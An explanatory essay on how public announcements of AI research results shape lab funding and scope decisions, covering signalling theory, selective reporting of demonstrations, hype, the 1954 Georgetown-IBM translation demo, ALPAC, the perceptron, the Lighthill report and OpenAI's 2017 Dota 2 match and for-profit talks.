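# How public announcements of research results affect funding and scope decisions in AI labs

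## How an announcement can change a lab's money and plans

The largest AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, regularly report what their newest systems can do. In response, investors put money in or hold it back, and the lab itself may expand one project and drop another, or bring a release forward. Its board and the government may also begin to ask harder questions. Most of the theory about how announcements have these effects comes from economists writing about job applicants and sociologists writing about biotechnology.

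An announcement is any deliberate report of a research result to people outside the team that produced it, such as a journal paper, a blog post, a staged demonstration, a call with reporters or an email to a wealthy backer. An announcement made only to funders, board members, officials or rivals is a private briefing. Private briefings are easy to overlook because they leave few public traces, though some have surfaced later, such as the emails about OpenAI's 2017 win at the video game Dota 2.

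### Who is involved, and why labs need outside money

Research leaders learn of a result first and know how many failed attempts came before it. Executives decide what to do with the news. The board and any parent company approve or refuse large budgets. Along with regulators and outside assessors, they oversee the lab and can question, delay or stop its work. Rivals read every announcement for hints about what to copy, and the press decides which announcements the public will hear about.

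Few of these people can check a technical claim for themselves. *Making Sense of Quantum Technology* (Löffler, van Veenen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar group around quantum computing. It classes policymakers, investors and journalists as non-expert stakeholders, meaning people who influence a field in which they have little formal training. Some investors in AI labs also sell computing services to those labs, so they gain from the labs' spending as well as from their success.

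AI labs depend on outside funding because of how much they spend. Their largest cost is usually compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, and they must commit to it years before they know what customers will pay. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, collected the public figures for OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025, Anthropic's operating losses exceeded $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. The company has at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about a decade, and it must pay roughly 80% of that even if it doesn't need the capacity. In a private presentation, OpenAI projected that from 2026 to 2030 it would spend $278 billion more than it took in.

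Investors have so far covered such gaps. OpenAI announced $122 billion of committed funding in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at $965 billion. Peterson calculated the annual revenue each company would need in ten years to justify its valuation. OpenAI would need $1.32 trillion if investors demand a 15% yearly return and the mature business keeps 25% of its revenue as cash, or $347 billion if they accept 10% and the business keeps 40%. In the more demanding case, about three quarters of the calculated value comes from cash generated after the tenth year.

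Financial accounts cannot settle a question about the late 2030s, so investors have to form a view from whatever evidence they can get, including striking research results. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national access to AI, says in passing that the labs are commercially fragile because they depend so heavily on continued market confidence.

### From a result to a decision

When a team gets a model to do something new, several steps have to happen before the result brings a bigger budget. Someone chooses what to report and to whom, the report attracts attention, the attention changes what people believe, and those beliefs bring in money or staff. The lab changes its decisions about scope, timing or oversight only after these steps. A scope decision is a choice about which projects to start, enlarge, narrow or stop, and how much compute and how many people they get.

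The process can fail at the first step, because the result may be wrong or may hold only under the conditions the team tested. If the result holds up, the lab still has to decide whether to announce it. It may decide not to, since a published method helps competitors, and it may prefer to tell only one investor.

The choice of words is also part of this step. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) coined the term "glosslighting" for using a familiar word in a narrow technical sense, so that the audience hears the broad meaning and the speaker can retreat to the narrow one. One of their examples is "reasoning", which in technical papers can mean little more than that a model writes intermediate text before its answer. The practice dates back to the start of the field, when John McCarthy chose the phrase "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to win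 funding for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni say their argument doesn't depend on anyone intending to deceive, since it concerns the foreseeable effects of such language and the rewards for producing them.

Good work can go unnoticed because it makes a dull headline. A private briefing avoids that risk because it doesn't depend on press coverage. Even a widely read announcement may not change investors' minds if they already expected the result. For the same reason, event studies, the standard method for measuring an announcement's effect on share prices, capture only the effect of the unexpected part of the news.

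An announcement that changes people's beliefs doesn't always help the lab that made it. A funder might conclude that the new technique is cheap to copy and back a rival. A lab with Anthropic's obligations could raise a great deal of money, spend it on existing contracts, and leave its list of projects unchanged. The effect on oversight is the hardest to predict, because an impressive result can alarm a regulator, but it can also make a hesitant board feel that the lab would lose too much by saying no.

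When an announcement brings in new money, the lab can buy more compute and use it to produce the next result it announces. An announcement can also lead a competitor to change its budget, even if the announcing lab's own budget and plans stay the same.

### What a funder can learn from a demonstration

A lab knows more about its own abilities than any investor does. A standard economic analysis of such situations goes back to Spence (1973). *Job Market Signaling* treats hiring as an investment under uncertainty, because the employer starts paying before finding out how good the worker is. Spence called the visible attributes that applicants can't control, such as age, indices. He called those they can acquire at a cost, such as education, signals. A signal separates good applicants from bad ones only if it costs the good ones less, since otherwise everyone would acquire the same amount of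 it.

His example has two kinds of worker, worth 1 and 2 to the employer. Education to level y costs the less productive worker y and the more productive worker y/2. The employer believes that anyone with at least y* of education is worth 2, so it pays them 2 and everyone else 1. Less productive workers then skip education if 1 > 2 − y*, and more productive workers get y* of education if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold whenever y* is between 1 and 2, and the employer's belief then proves correct even though education has made nobody more productive. Any threshold in that range sorts the workers equally well, so a higher one only raises costs for the more productive workers. Similarly, if funders came to expect ever more lavish demonstrations, capable labs could end up spending more to prove the same thing.

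Most of what a lab spends on a demonstration goes to the attempts it takes to get one. A funder might give a lab a 10% chance of being strong, knowing that a single attempt at a particular demonstration succeeds with probability 0.6 at strong labs and 0.1 at weak ones. Out of 1,000 such labs making one attempt each, 60 of the 100 strong labs and 90 of the 900 weak labs would succeed. Since 60 of the 150 successful labs would be strong, seeing the demonstration should raise the funder's estimate from 10% to 40%.

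Now let every lab try five times and show only the best attempt. A strong lab fails all five times with probability 0.4⁵, about 1%, so 99 of the 100 strong labs end up with a demonstration. A weak lab fails all five times with probability 0.9⁵, about 59%, so roughly 369 of the 900 weak labs have one as well. The funder sees exactly the same thing as before, but it now comes from 468 labs of which 99 are strong, and the estimate should rise to only about 21%. In general, if p is the funder's starting estimate, s and w are the success rates of strong and weak labs, and n is the number of attempts, the new estimate is

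$$\frac{p\,[1-(1-s)^n]}{p\,[1-(1-s)^n]+(1-p)\,[1-(1-w)^n]}$$

With 20 attempts, the probability is 11%, and the demonstration provides almost no evidence. A funder who doesn't know about the hidden attempts will still think the probability is 40%.

The remedy is to report the number of attempts along with the successes. If a lab reports one success in five attempts, the funder's estimate should fall to about 2.5%, well below where it started. Three successes in five attempts would raise it to 83%. Strong labs therefore have good reason to publish their full record, while weak labs have good reason to withhold theirs.

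A lab's silence is also evidence about its strength. A lab with nothing to show has a 4.7% chance of being strong if every lab gets one attempt, but only a 0.2% chance if every lab gets five. So the easier it is to produce an impressive result, the more it hurts a lab not to have one, which partly explains why labs feel they must keep announcing things.

The example assumes that attempts are independent. Real attempts by one team share people and methods, so a fifth try adds less than calculated, and the true figure would lie between 21% and 40%.

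Spence's condition about cost also applies here. A strong lab needs 1.7 attempts on average to get its demonstration, and a weak lab needs ten. At $1 million an attempt, the weak lab spends $8.3 million more on average. But if the demonstration would bring in a $100 million investment, the weak lab will still pay for all ten attempts, and investors can't use the demonstration to tell the two labs apart.

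In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) applied the same algebra to medicine to estimate how likely a positive finding is to be true when several teams have tested the same idea and one reports success. In his example, researchers search 100,000 gene variants for the ten or so that affect the risk of schizophrenia. A positive finding from a lone team has about a 12 in 10,000 chance of being true. If ten teams search and one finds something, the chance falls to 1.5 in 10,000. Ioannidis expected findings to be less reliable where financial interests are large and many teams compete. He also mentioned artificial intelligence methods as a case where researchers report only their best results.

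*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a handful of companies could test several versions of a model in private on Chatbot Arena, a widely followed ranking of AI systems, and keep the best score. Meta privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

AI labs differ from Spence's job applicants in how often they return to the market. He restricted his model to people who enter the market so rarely that a reputation for honesty isn't worth building. Frontier labs, the few that build the most capable models, go back to investors every year or so. A lab that oversells this year's result may find it harder to raise money in the next round, and that threat can partly replace the costly signals that strangers need to be believed.

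### Promises that become requirements

Signalling theory treats an announcement as evidence about a quality the lab already has. Sociologists of technology have been more interested in how the lab deals with the consequences of what it said. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) propose studying how people use forecasts to gather resources and coordinate work, rather than making forecasts themselves. The approach was well enough established for Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) to use its name in the title of a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*.

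The central idea comes from Van Lente's (1993) doctoral thesis, *Promising technology*, in which he argued that promises turn into requirements. He found this happening at three very different scales: a research project at the chemicals company AKZO, the growth of membrane technology, and the international race for high-definition television.

An AI lab's executives might tell investors that a new training method will lead to a system that does useful scientific work. The investors pay for that system, the lab hires people to build it and sets a schedule, and a competitor starts a similar project to avoid falling behind. The promise protects the project at first. But if the researchers find a more interesting direction a year later, they can't simply switch to it, because the lab has promised investors the scientific system.

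*Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) describes a case in which high expectations ended badly. In the 1990s several companies, including Imutran, a British firm funded by the drug company Novartis, hoped to transplant organs from genetically altered animals into people. A member of the field's regulatory body recalled that the treatment had seemed imminent. High hopes also weakened oversight, because British rules weighed the suffering of laboratory animals against expected benefits, and enormous expected benefits could justify severe experiments on primates. The animal studies went poorly. Novartis then withdrew its funding almost overnight, just as leaked reports accused the company of concealing negative findings.

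Brown borrows van Lente's explanation for the suddenness. As doubts grow, supporters have to make bolder claims to keep everyone involved, until they can't sustain them and the arrangement collapses all at once. This is plausible for Imutran, though poor results and a leak would be enough on their own to frighten off most funders. The regulators were also speaking years later, and one admitted to "being wise after the event".

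### Hype, and whether it does any good

Hype means claims or expectations that run ahead of the evidence available at the time, so a claim can be hype when someone makes it and still come true. Löffler and colleagues distinguish an exaggerated tone from a large wave of media coverage, which often occur together but can occur separately. They also discuss alarmism, the negative counterpart of hype, and report a suggestion that it can steer funding in the same way. For example, fear that quantum computers will break today's encryption may direct money towards new kinds of encryption.

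Many critics think hype wastes money and effort. In *Research as Resistance*, Sramek and Yatani (2025) argue that it rewards the fastest possible rise in a company's value and sacrifices anything durable. They cite the office-rental company WeWork, whose valuation fell from $47 billion to $360.9 million in four years. They think university researchers contribute to the problem because fashionable topics bring grants and publications. Brown gives the example of the genetics company deCODE. Many Icelanders invested their own savings in it after their government promoted it, and the shares later lost more than nine tenths of their value.

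Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AI has produced a particularly stubborn variety of hype. Artificial general intelligence, a system able to perform any intellectual task a person can, has no agreed definition or specified arrival date. Promises about it are therefore almost impossible to test now, so they can keep attracting investment indefinitely. This fairly describes some executives' speeches but fits the labs' business less well, because investors can also look at sales. Anthropic's sales were running at more than $47 billion a year by May 2026.

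Others argue that new technology needs high expectations. A chip factory, a university course and a ten-year investment fund all have to start before anyone knows whether the research will work, and each makes sense only if the others go ahead. Joly and Le Renard (2021) describe promises as a way to coordinate many people's expectations, which makes the future predictable enough for them to act. Brown goes further and says that a promise almost has to be exaggerated to attract allies and investment against competing promises. In *After Hype* (2026), Pollock and Williams treat hype as part of the infrastructure of the digital economy, something that people now calculate and manage.

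Brown holds both of these positions, which are closer than they look. A shared expectation coordinates people equally well whether it is right or wrong, so the process that builds a useful industry can also commit everyone to an approach that fails. A boom can also ruin its investors but leave the field with laboratories and trained staff. The evidence for both positions is mostly case studies and theoretical argument, from which we can't tell how much exaggeration would have been enough.

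### Separating the announcement from the result

An announcement often isn't the cause of a large investment that follows it. OpenAI announced its $122 billion round at the end of March 2026, but SoftBank had signed for $30 billion of it on February 27, so OpenAI's research posts from March can't explain SoftBank's commitment. Peterson points out that announcement dates differ from negotiation dates, and that a company's later disclosures can't show what its investors knew when they agreed on a price.

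Three questions help to sort such cases out:

1. Was the decision already planned before the announcement?
2. Would the result alone have produced the decision, even if the lab had told nobody outside?
3. Do documents written at the time link the decision to the announcement?

If a lab already planned to raise money before an announcement, the case that the announcement caused the fundraising is weaker. But the announcement may still have led the lab to raise twice as much as it planned, or to raise the money six months sooner.

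It is harder to tell whether the result would have changed the lab's plans without an announcement, because that never happened. A lab's leaders see a result before the public does, and they may enlarge a project simply because the method works. The best evidence is what the lab did between discovery and publication. If it moved staff and compute during those weeks, public reaction can't have been the reason. If it moved them only after customers or investors had responded, the announcement is a much more likely reason.

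Emails and board minutes are better evidence than interviews because people misremember what they expected. Brown and Michael found that people commonly revise these memories to fit what later happened, and founders describing their own success have more reason than most to do so. Documents from the time are slanted too, since an email asking a backer for money will make the latest result sound decisive. But they do establish the order of events, including the date a funder first heard the news, which may be weeks before the public did.

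## Public demonstrations and government funding, 1954 to 1973

Governments provided most of the money for the first two decades of AI research. In the United States, it came chiefly from the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The usual story of those years is that researchers promised too much, disappointed their funders and lost their grants. People call the lean periods that followed "AI winters". The story relies mainly on three episodes: a translation demonstration in New York in 1954, the US Navy's presentation of a learning machine in 1958, and a critical report on British AI research in 1973. The translation case is the best test of the story because dated grant records and a CIA statement to Congress survive.

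### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

Leon Dostert ran the language institute at Georgetown University and had set up the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials. In June 1952 he attended the first conference on machine translation, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as a sceptic and left convinced. Hutchins writes in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that Dostert decided a small working experiment would be worth more than further theory. Dostert was a friend of IBM's head, Thomas J. Watson, and IBM agreed to provide a programmer and time on its new 701 computer.

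On January 7, 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched more than 60 Russian sentences onto cards. The computer printed an English translation of each within seconds, in front of reporters, scientists and government officials. It used six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries.

Each entry gave at most two English equivalents, along with some numerical tags. The Russian word "o", for example, can mean "about" or "of", and carried the tag 141. When the program reached that tag, it checked the preceding word for tag 241 or 242, and printed the first meaning for 241 and the second for 242. "Nauka" (science) carried 242, so "nauka o" came out as "science of". Other rules checked the following word, reversed the order of two words, or left one out.

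The demonstration worked so well because Paul Garvin, the project's linguist, wrote the tags to fit the sentences. One Russian verb in the set can mean "appears" or "constitutes". Garvin tagged the name Vladimir so that the program would translate the verb after it as "appears", and tagged several nouns so that it would choose "constitutes" after them. In "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry", the program chose "constitutes" because of the tag on "compounds", the word next to the verb, even though the subject is "science". Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery". The set also contained no questions, negatives or sentences with more than one clause.

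The 1954 Georgetown-IBM demonstration was genuine in that the computer produced the English sentences by running the program. Most of the sentences were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "TNT is produced from coal", so a bigger dictionary would have let the system translate more sentences of the same kind. The dozen or so sentences on general subjects depended on dictionary entries written for the demonstration. IBM put three of these in its press release, and nearly every newspaper printed them, so the public mostly saw the examples that were the weakest evidence of a general ability to translate.

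In IBM's release, *701 Translator* (1954), Dostert predicted that machines might be translating important subject areas in several languages in "five, perhaps three years". He estimated that scientific and technical writing in general might need as many as 100 rules. He acknowledged that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other, and he called the event a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights.

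The newspapers also reported the limits, but they promised more. Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, told readers of the New York Times that the vocabulary was only 250 words but that there were "no foreseeable limits" to how many the machine could store. Storing words was easier than choosing between their meanings, however, and each added word brought more meanings to choose between. In the New York Herald Tribune, Ubell (1954), in *It's all done by machine*, wrote that "no human mind intervened" after the Russian was entered, which was true but left out the human work done beforehand. Ubell also expected the machine to handle one day a sentence about a pilot who taxied her plane on the apron and went home to do housework. No other reporter mentioned the example, and Hutchins thinks Ubell invented it.

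Most other researchers in the field first heard of the project from the newspapers, which annoyed them. They also thought the system was far too incomplete to show, and they objected to presenting tailored output as true translation.

### Who paid for machine translation, and when

*Language and Machines* (1966), a review by the government's Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), dates Georgetown's first grant to June 29, 1956, almost two and a half years after the demonstration. The CIA supplied $65,000 of the $100,000, and the National Science Foundation supplied the rest. Hutchins describes the CIA money as the "immediate result" of the demonstration, but that doesn't fit the dates. The earliest grant on the foundation's list, for $18,700 in October 1954, went to MIT, which hadn't given a demonstration.

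In *Machine Translation*, a statement prepared for a congressional committee, the CIA official Borel (1960) dated the agency's interest in the field to 1951. CIA representatives attended the same 1952 conference as Dostert, and over the next two years or so the agency reviewed proposals from MIT, Georgetown and the Battelle Memorial Institute. Early in 1955 it took one of Dostert's proposals to the National Science Foundation and asked the Defense Department whether it was interested. The department's representatives declined to pay. They said they would be very interested in such a device "once its feasibility has been firmly established", although Dostert had told the press a year earlier that feasibility was "definitely established".

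So the demonstration didn't create the CIA's interest or persuade the Defense Department. It may well have helped Dostert's proposals stand out, and Hutchins notes that many commentators thought the demonstration was meant to raise funds. But Borel never mentioned it when he explained how the funding began. Dostert also had the advantage of being a good friend of Allen Dulles, the CIA's director. *Brief History Of Machine Translation Research* (Dostert, 1957) dates the field's rise to scientific respectability from the 1952 conference.

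The demonstration had a clearer effect in the Soviet Union. Dimitrij Panov, who directed a Soviet scientific information institute, apparently saw the system at IBM in early 1954. That October he wrote a report on the prospects for computing, which prompted the KGB to support translation research in Moscow. By 1956 a Soviet team had a prototype ready to demonstrate. Restrictions on Soviet computing had eased after Stalin's death in 1953, so a similar programme might have started without the IBM demonstration. By 1960 Borel was telling Congress that the Soviet effort was considerably larger than the American one.

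After Georgetown received its funding, it hired more than 20 researchers, who dropped the 1954 coding scheme after studying it for a few months. By January 1957, four groups were each working on a different method. The grants ALPAC lists for Georgetown add up to about $1.7 million, and almost none of that went into the system the reporters had seen.

### The ALPAC report

The CIA wanted what Borel called a usable product, even if its translations were far from perfect. Borel traced this aim to 1951, before Dostert had promised anything, which suggests that the requirement did not grow out of Dostert's promises.

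In 1963 the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which were paying for machine translation research, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The following April the academy formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The committee thought such research could be funded either for its scientific interest or for a clear practical benefit. It decided that the agencies had mostly been paying for the practical benefit, so it set out to learn how much translation the government needed and what that translation cost.

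The report found no shortage of translators. The federal employment service in Washington had about 500 registered and no requests for a full-time translator. The Air Force's machine translations, which people then corrected, cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside contractors charged $33. A government translation service did better work for $16 per 1,000 English words. The Air Force system took an average of 109 days to process a document. In one test, people who read uncorrected machine translations of physics texts were 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

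ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It also printed recent samples next to sentences from the 1954 system, noted that the older ones read better, and called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers this comparison a major flaw, because the recent systems were general ones translating unprepared text, while the 1954 system was small and built for a fixed set of sentences. This criticism is a little harsh, since the committee did describe the 1954 material as "simple, or selected, text" and dismissed such results as having no practical significance. The committee's case rested on costs and reading tests, and would have been just as strong without the comparison.

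Hutchins credits the report with ending substantial US funding for machine translation for some 20 years, and recalls that interest in the subject became "almost shameful". But he also lists projects that had already lost their support. The universities of Washington and Michigan stopped in 1962 and Harvard in 1964, and Georgetown received no funding after 1963. Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. Air Force spending fell and then recovered before the report, from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962 and more than $2 million in 1964, the year the committee first met.

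Pierce recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. He did so because a reviewing committee feared that agencies would read the ALPAC report as a reason to stop funding both machine translation and computational linguistics. By ALPAC's count, the government had spent $19.8 million on machine translation and related work over about ten years, or roughly $2 million a year. Hutchins puts the amount that actually went to American translation research at $12 million to $13 million.

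### The perceptron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, designed the perceptron as a simple model of how a brain might learn to recognise things. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and answers yes if the total passes a threshold. When it gets an example wrong, it adjusts the weights slightly towards the right answer. If some set of weights sorts all the examples correctly, this procedure will find such a set after a finite number of mistakes.

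In July 1958, the Navy invited reporters to Washington to see Rosenblatt's work on the perceptron, which it was already funding. No perceptron had been built yet, so Rosenblatt simulated one on an IBM 704, a general-purpose computer. After about 50 trials, the simulation began to distinguish cards with squares marked on the left from cards with squares marked on the right. The New York Times reported the next day that the Navy expected the finished machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The first version was expected to take about a year and cost $100,000.

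In a 1962 book Rosenblatt compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but they weren't the only ones to blame. The Times attributed the forecast to the Navy, and Rosenblatt himself had told reporters that this would be the first device to think as the human brain does. The publicity can't explain the Navy's original decision to fund him, since the Navy was already his funder when it made the announcement, but it did make the perceptron a target. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who worked at MIT on a rival approach that programmed computers with explicit symbols and rules, began a mathematical study of what perceptrons could do. Papert admitted in 1988 that some hostility had gone into the study, and that the money and effort going to such machines had bothered him and Minsky.

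Their book, *Perceptrons* (1969), contains real proofs, and the simplest case is short enough to give here. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and a threshold $\theta$. It should answer yes when exactly one input is 1. That requires

$$w_1>\theta,\qquad w_2>\theta,\qquad 0\le\theta,\qquad w_1+w_2\le\theta$$

The first two conditions give $w_1+w_2>2\theta$. Since $\theta$ isn't negative, $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, so the sum must exceed $\theta$. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights will work, however long the machine trains.

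Rosenblatt's perceptrons had a layer of fixed detectors between the input and the weights, so they could handle this small example. Minsky and Papert therefore proved more general limits. They showed that a perceptron can tell whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even only if at least one detector receives input from every point. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, a perceptron needs detectors that cover more and more points as the image grows. For large images, this defeats the purpose of combining many simple local detectors.

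The proofs don't apply to networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Two layers can solve the two-input problem by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. In 1969 there was no widely known way to train such networks, and Minsky and Papert wrote that, in their judgement, the extension to more layers would be sterile. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a training method that made multilayer networks useful.

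Researchers had begun leaving neural networks before the book appeared, although it often gets the blame for ending the first wave of that research. A leading group at the Stanford Research Institute had turned to building a mobile robot by 1966, and Rosenblatt was by then studying memory in rats. The book probably did more to discourage researchers from returning than to make them leave.

### The Lighthill report

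The Science Research Council was the main public funder of academic AI in Britain. It had to decide how much to give a small, expensive field whose leading researchers, at Edinburgh, were quarrelling. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion, and published his report in 1973 together with replies from people who knew the field.

Lighthill divided AI into three parts. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and behaviour. He thought both were worthwhile, A as an extension of engineering and C as an extension of psychology and neuroscience. He objected to category B, the building of general-purpose robots and problem-solving programs, which researchers had described as a bridge between the other two. *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson,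 2025) quotes the report's complaint that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". Lighthill relied on ALPAC's negative 1966 verdict on American machine translation, which became evidence against British robotics.

Lighthill's technical argument concerned the combinatorial explosion. A program that considers ten possible moves at each step has 100 sequences to examine after two steps and ten billion after ten. He argued that programs succeeded on toy problems because there were few possibilities to examine, and that they handled larger problems only when people supplied detailed knowledge of the subject.

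Researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion since the 1950s, and much of their work went into reducing the search. Their stronger objection was to Lighthill's categories. John McCarthy, who debated Lighthill on BBC television, argued that intelligent problem solving was a subject in its own right and didn't have to be justified as a bridge to anything else. Donald Michie, who led the robotics work at Edinburgh, also defended the field. Lighthill was right that the methods of 1973 failed on large problems, but he mistook a limit of those methods for a limit of artificial intelligence as a whole.

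The council cut its support for general AI and robotics, and research continued on a smaller scale, mainly at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. Large-scale funding resumed in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a British response to Japan's announcement that it would build a new generation of intelligent computers.

### Hype and other causes of the AI winters

Some of the American cuts had causes unrelated to AI researchers' promises. In late 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research that lacked a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. It applied to every science. Congress softened the wording a year later, but the department's research agency, until then the most generous funder of open-ended AI work, kept moving towards projects with military uses and shorter deadlines. The Vietnam War was also straining the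 budget and making military funding unpopular on campuses.

Wilson summarises the computer scientist James Hendler's explanation for a later AI winter, in the 1980s. Hendler blamed cuts in US government funding in the 1970s, which took five to ten years to have an effect because projects already approved continued to completion. He also blamed researchers who "disowned" their commercially successful expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's rules), and the arrival of cheap hardware, which disrupted the established order in research. Wilson uses this history to advise researchers not to inflate expectations, but of these causes only the funding cuts have much to do with broken promises. Even that link is weak, because Hendler took the rationale for the American cuts from Lighthill, who was advising a British council.

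The technical limits would have caused trouble in any case. Even without Dostert's forecasts, the Air Force would have been paying $36 for work that it could get for less elsewhere. Officials weren't wholly taken in, either, and the US House of Representatives (1960) described the 1954 experiment as a success "on a limited basis". Hutchins nevertheless believes that the agencies accepted optimistic predictions far too uncritically and spent too much. If so, hype mattered mainly while funding was growing, by making the programmes bigger and tying them to practical results, which gave reviewers a test that the programmes could easily fail.

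How widely a disappointing result affected funding depended a good deal on who the funders were. The Defense Department supplied about 60% of the money on ALPAC's list and coordinated its spending with the CIA and the National Science Foundation, so one committee could reach nearly every American sponsor at once. Lighthill needed to convince only one council. But these funders could support work for years without a product to sell, and because they used translations themselves, they could compare machine output with what a human translator would charge. Private investors usually can't test a lab's work this way, and they may all lose confidence together, but researchers turned down by one investor can try another. The translation group at Texas stopped work in 1975 and resumed in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens.

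## OpenAI's Dota 2 win in 2017 and the plan for a for-profit company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab that depended on donations. Its founders included Elon Musk, its largest donor; Sam Altman, now its chief executive; Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer; and Ilya Sutskever, who led its research. In August 2017, a program the lab had trained beat a professional player at the video game Dota 2 in front of a large crowd. That night Musk told the others it was time for OpenAI's next step, and the four were soon negotiating over a for-profit company.

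The record of those weeks is unusually full because Musk later sued OpenAI. OpenAI (2024) published a selection of emails and texts in response, Musk's lawyers filed others as exhibits, and *OpenAI Email Archives* compiles documents from both sides. Each side picked the documents that helped its case, and OpenAI blacked out many passages in its set. The two sets also differ in small ways. For example, Altman answers an angry email from Musk within the same minute in OpenAI's copy, but the court's copy dates his answer to the next morning.

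### The need for compute

Musk doubted the nonprofit structure before OpenAI launched. In November 2015 he told Altman that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. The following February he wrote that OpenAI needed to achieve something significant in the next 6 to 9 months to show that it was "for real". He wanted to impress leading researchers, whom OpenAI hoped to hire, and didn't mention investors. Sutskever replied that the staff could produce a conventionally significant result in that time, but a field-changing one would take longer. He thought good ideas mattered more than large computing clusters.

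By June 2017 Sutskever considered computing power much more important than he had before. In an update to Musk on June 12, he attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. He explained that until recently, extra machines had let a lab run more experiments but hadn't made any single experiment much faster. Now hundreds of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that train most AI models) could work on one experiment at once. Each of OpenAI's Dota experiments already used more than 1,000 processor cores, and these covered only a simplified one-on-one game. The full five-on-five game would need experiments at least ten times larger. Sutskever asked for ten times as many GPUs within one to two months, and Musk answered the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to stop compute from being a constraint.

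Musk also phoned Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, which was already selling OpenAI computing at a steep discount. The Dota project needed 10,000 servers with the latest GPUs, according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the court documents. Musk's lawyers later wrote that Nadella agreed to provide more discounted computing. Musk was more cautious in his email after the call, writing that Nadella would discuss the request with his team and that there was a good chance they would do it.

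On July 12 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a memo on what it would take to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and he estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, had about 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. He also wanted to expand the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020. He thought less than $10 billion of hardware might eventually be enough for AGI.

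Sutskever wrote in the memo that funding needs would rise in "lockstep" with the size of the results, because more impressive results would take larger experiments. He was not claiming there that good results attract money. But he put having the best AI results each year first on his list of requirements, and he called funding the biggest thing outside the lab's direct control.

Brockman met Musk the next day and described the meeting in texts to Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's liaison with OpenAI. He and Musk had agreed to announce the Dota result around The International, the game's annual world championship. Brockman's team had planned to say in advance that its program had beaten the best one-on-one player, and then let visitors play against it at a terminal. Musk suggested a match against the best player from the winning team instead, which Brockman preferred. Musk also told him to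 do what was needed about GPUs. They discussed a merger with Cerebras, a start-up that designs AI chips, which led to a conversation about OpenAI's structure. Musk said a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be right any more, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed.

On July 21, three weeks before the match, Brockman set out a schedule after Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI. OpenAI would remain a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit research and hardware company in 2018, and later turn into a government project. Musk replied that he had a "tentative game plan" to discuss.

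### The match and the talks that followed

On August 11, 2017, on stage in Seattle, OpenAI's program beat Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, one of the best-known Dota 2 professionals. The program had learned by playing against copies of itself. They played one-on-one, which removes most of what makes Dota 2 hard, including teamwork and nearly all of the choice of characters.

The program also had weaknesses that the stage match didn't reveal. In early July it could beat a tester ranked in the top 30 in North America, but it lost to people who played strangely. Sutskever reported on July 20 that opponents could no longer exploit it. Yet visitors to the championship later beat it with unusual tactics, several of which OpenAI described in a blog post the following week. So the match was good evidence of skill against conventional play, but weaker evidence that the program could handle unusual tactics.

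Musk emailed the other three founders that evening to ask for a meeting or call the next day. "Time to make the next step for OpenAI," he wrote. "This is the triggering event." OpenAI blacked out the beginning of the message, and the visible part mentions neither Dota nor a for-profit company. The date makes it fairly safe to connect the email to the match, but the evidence linking it to a for-profit company is the July conversations and what the founders did next.

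The four founders spent nearly six weeks negotiating. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that Altman first proposed dividing the shares equally among them, and that Musk rejected this. Musk also stopped his quarterly donations during the talks. In late August, Zilis summarised Brockman and Sutskever's position. They expected to need much more than $100 million at the start, because the data centre alone would cost that much. They could accept Musk having nearly full control for two or three years, but only with a firm guarantee that no one person would have absolute control of AGI afterwards. Musk found this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company.

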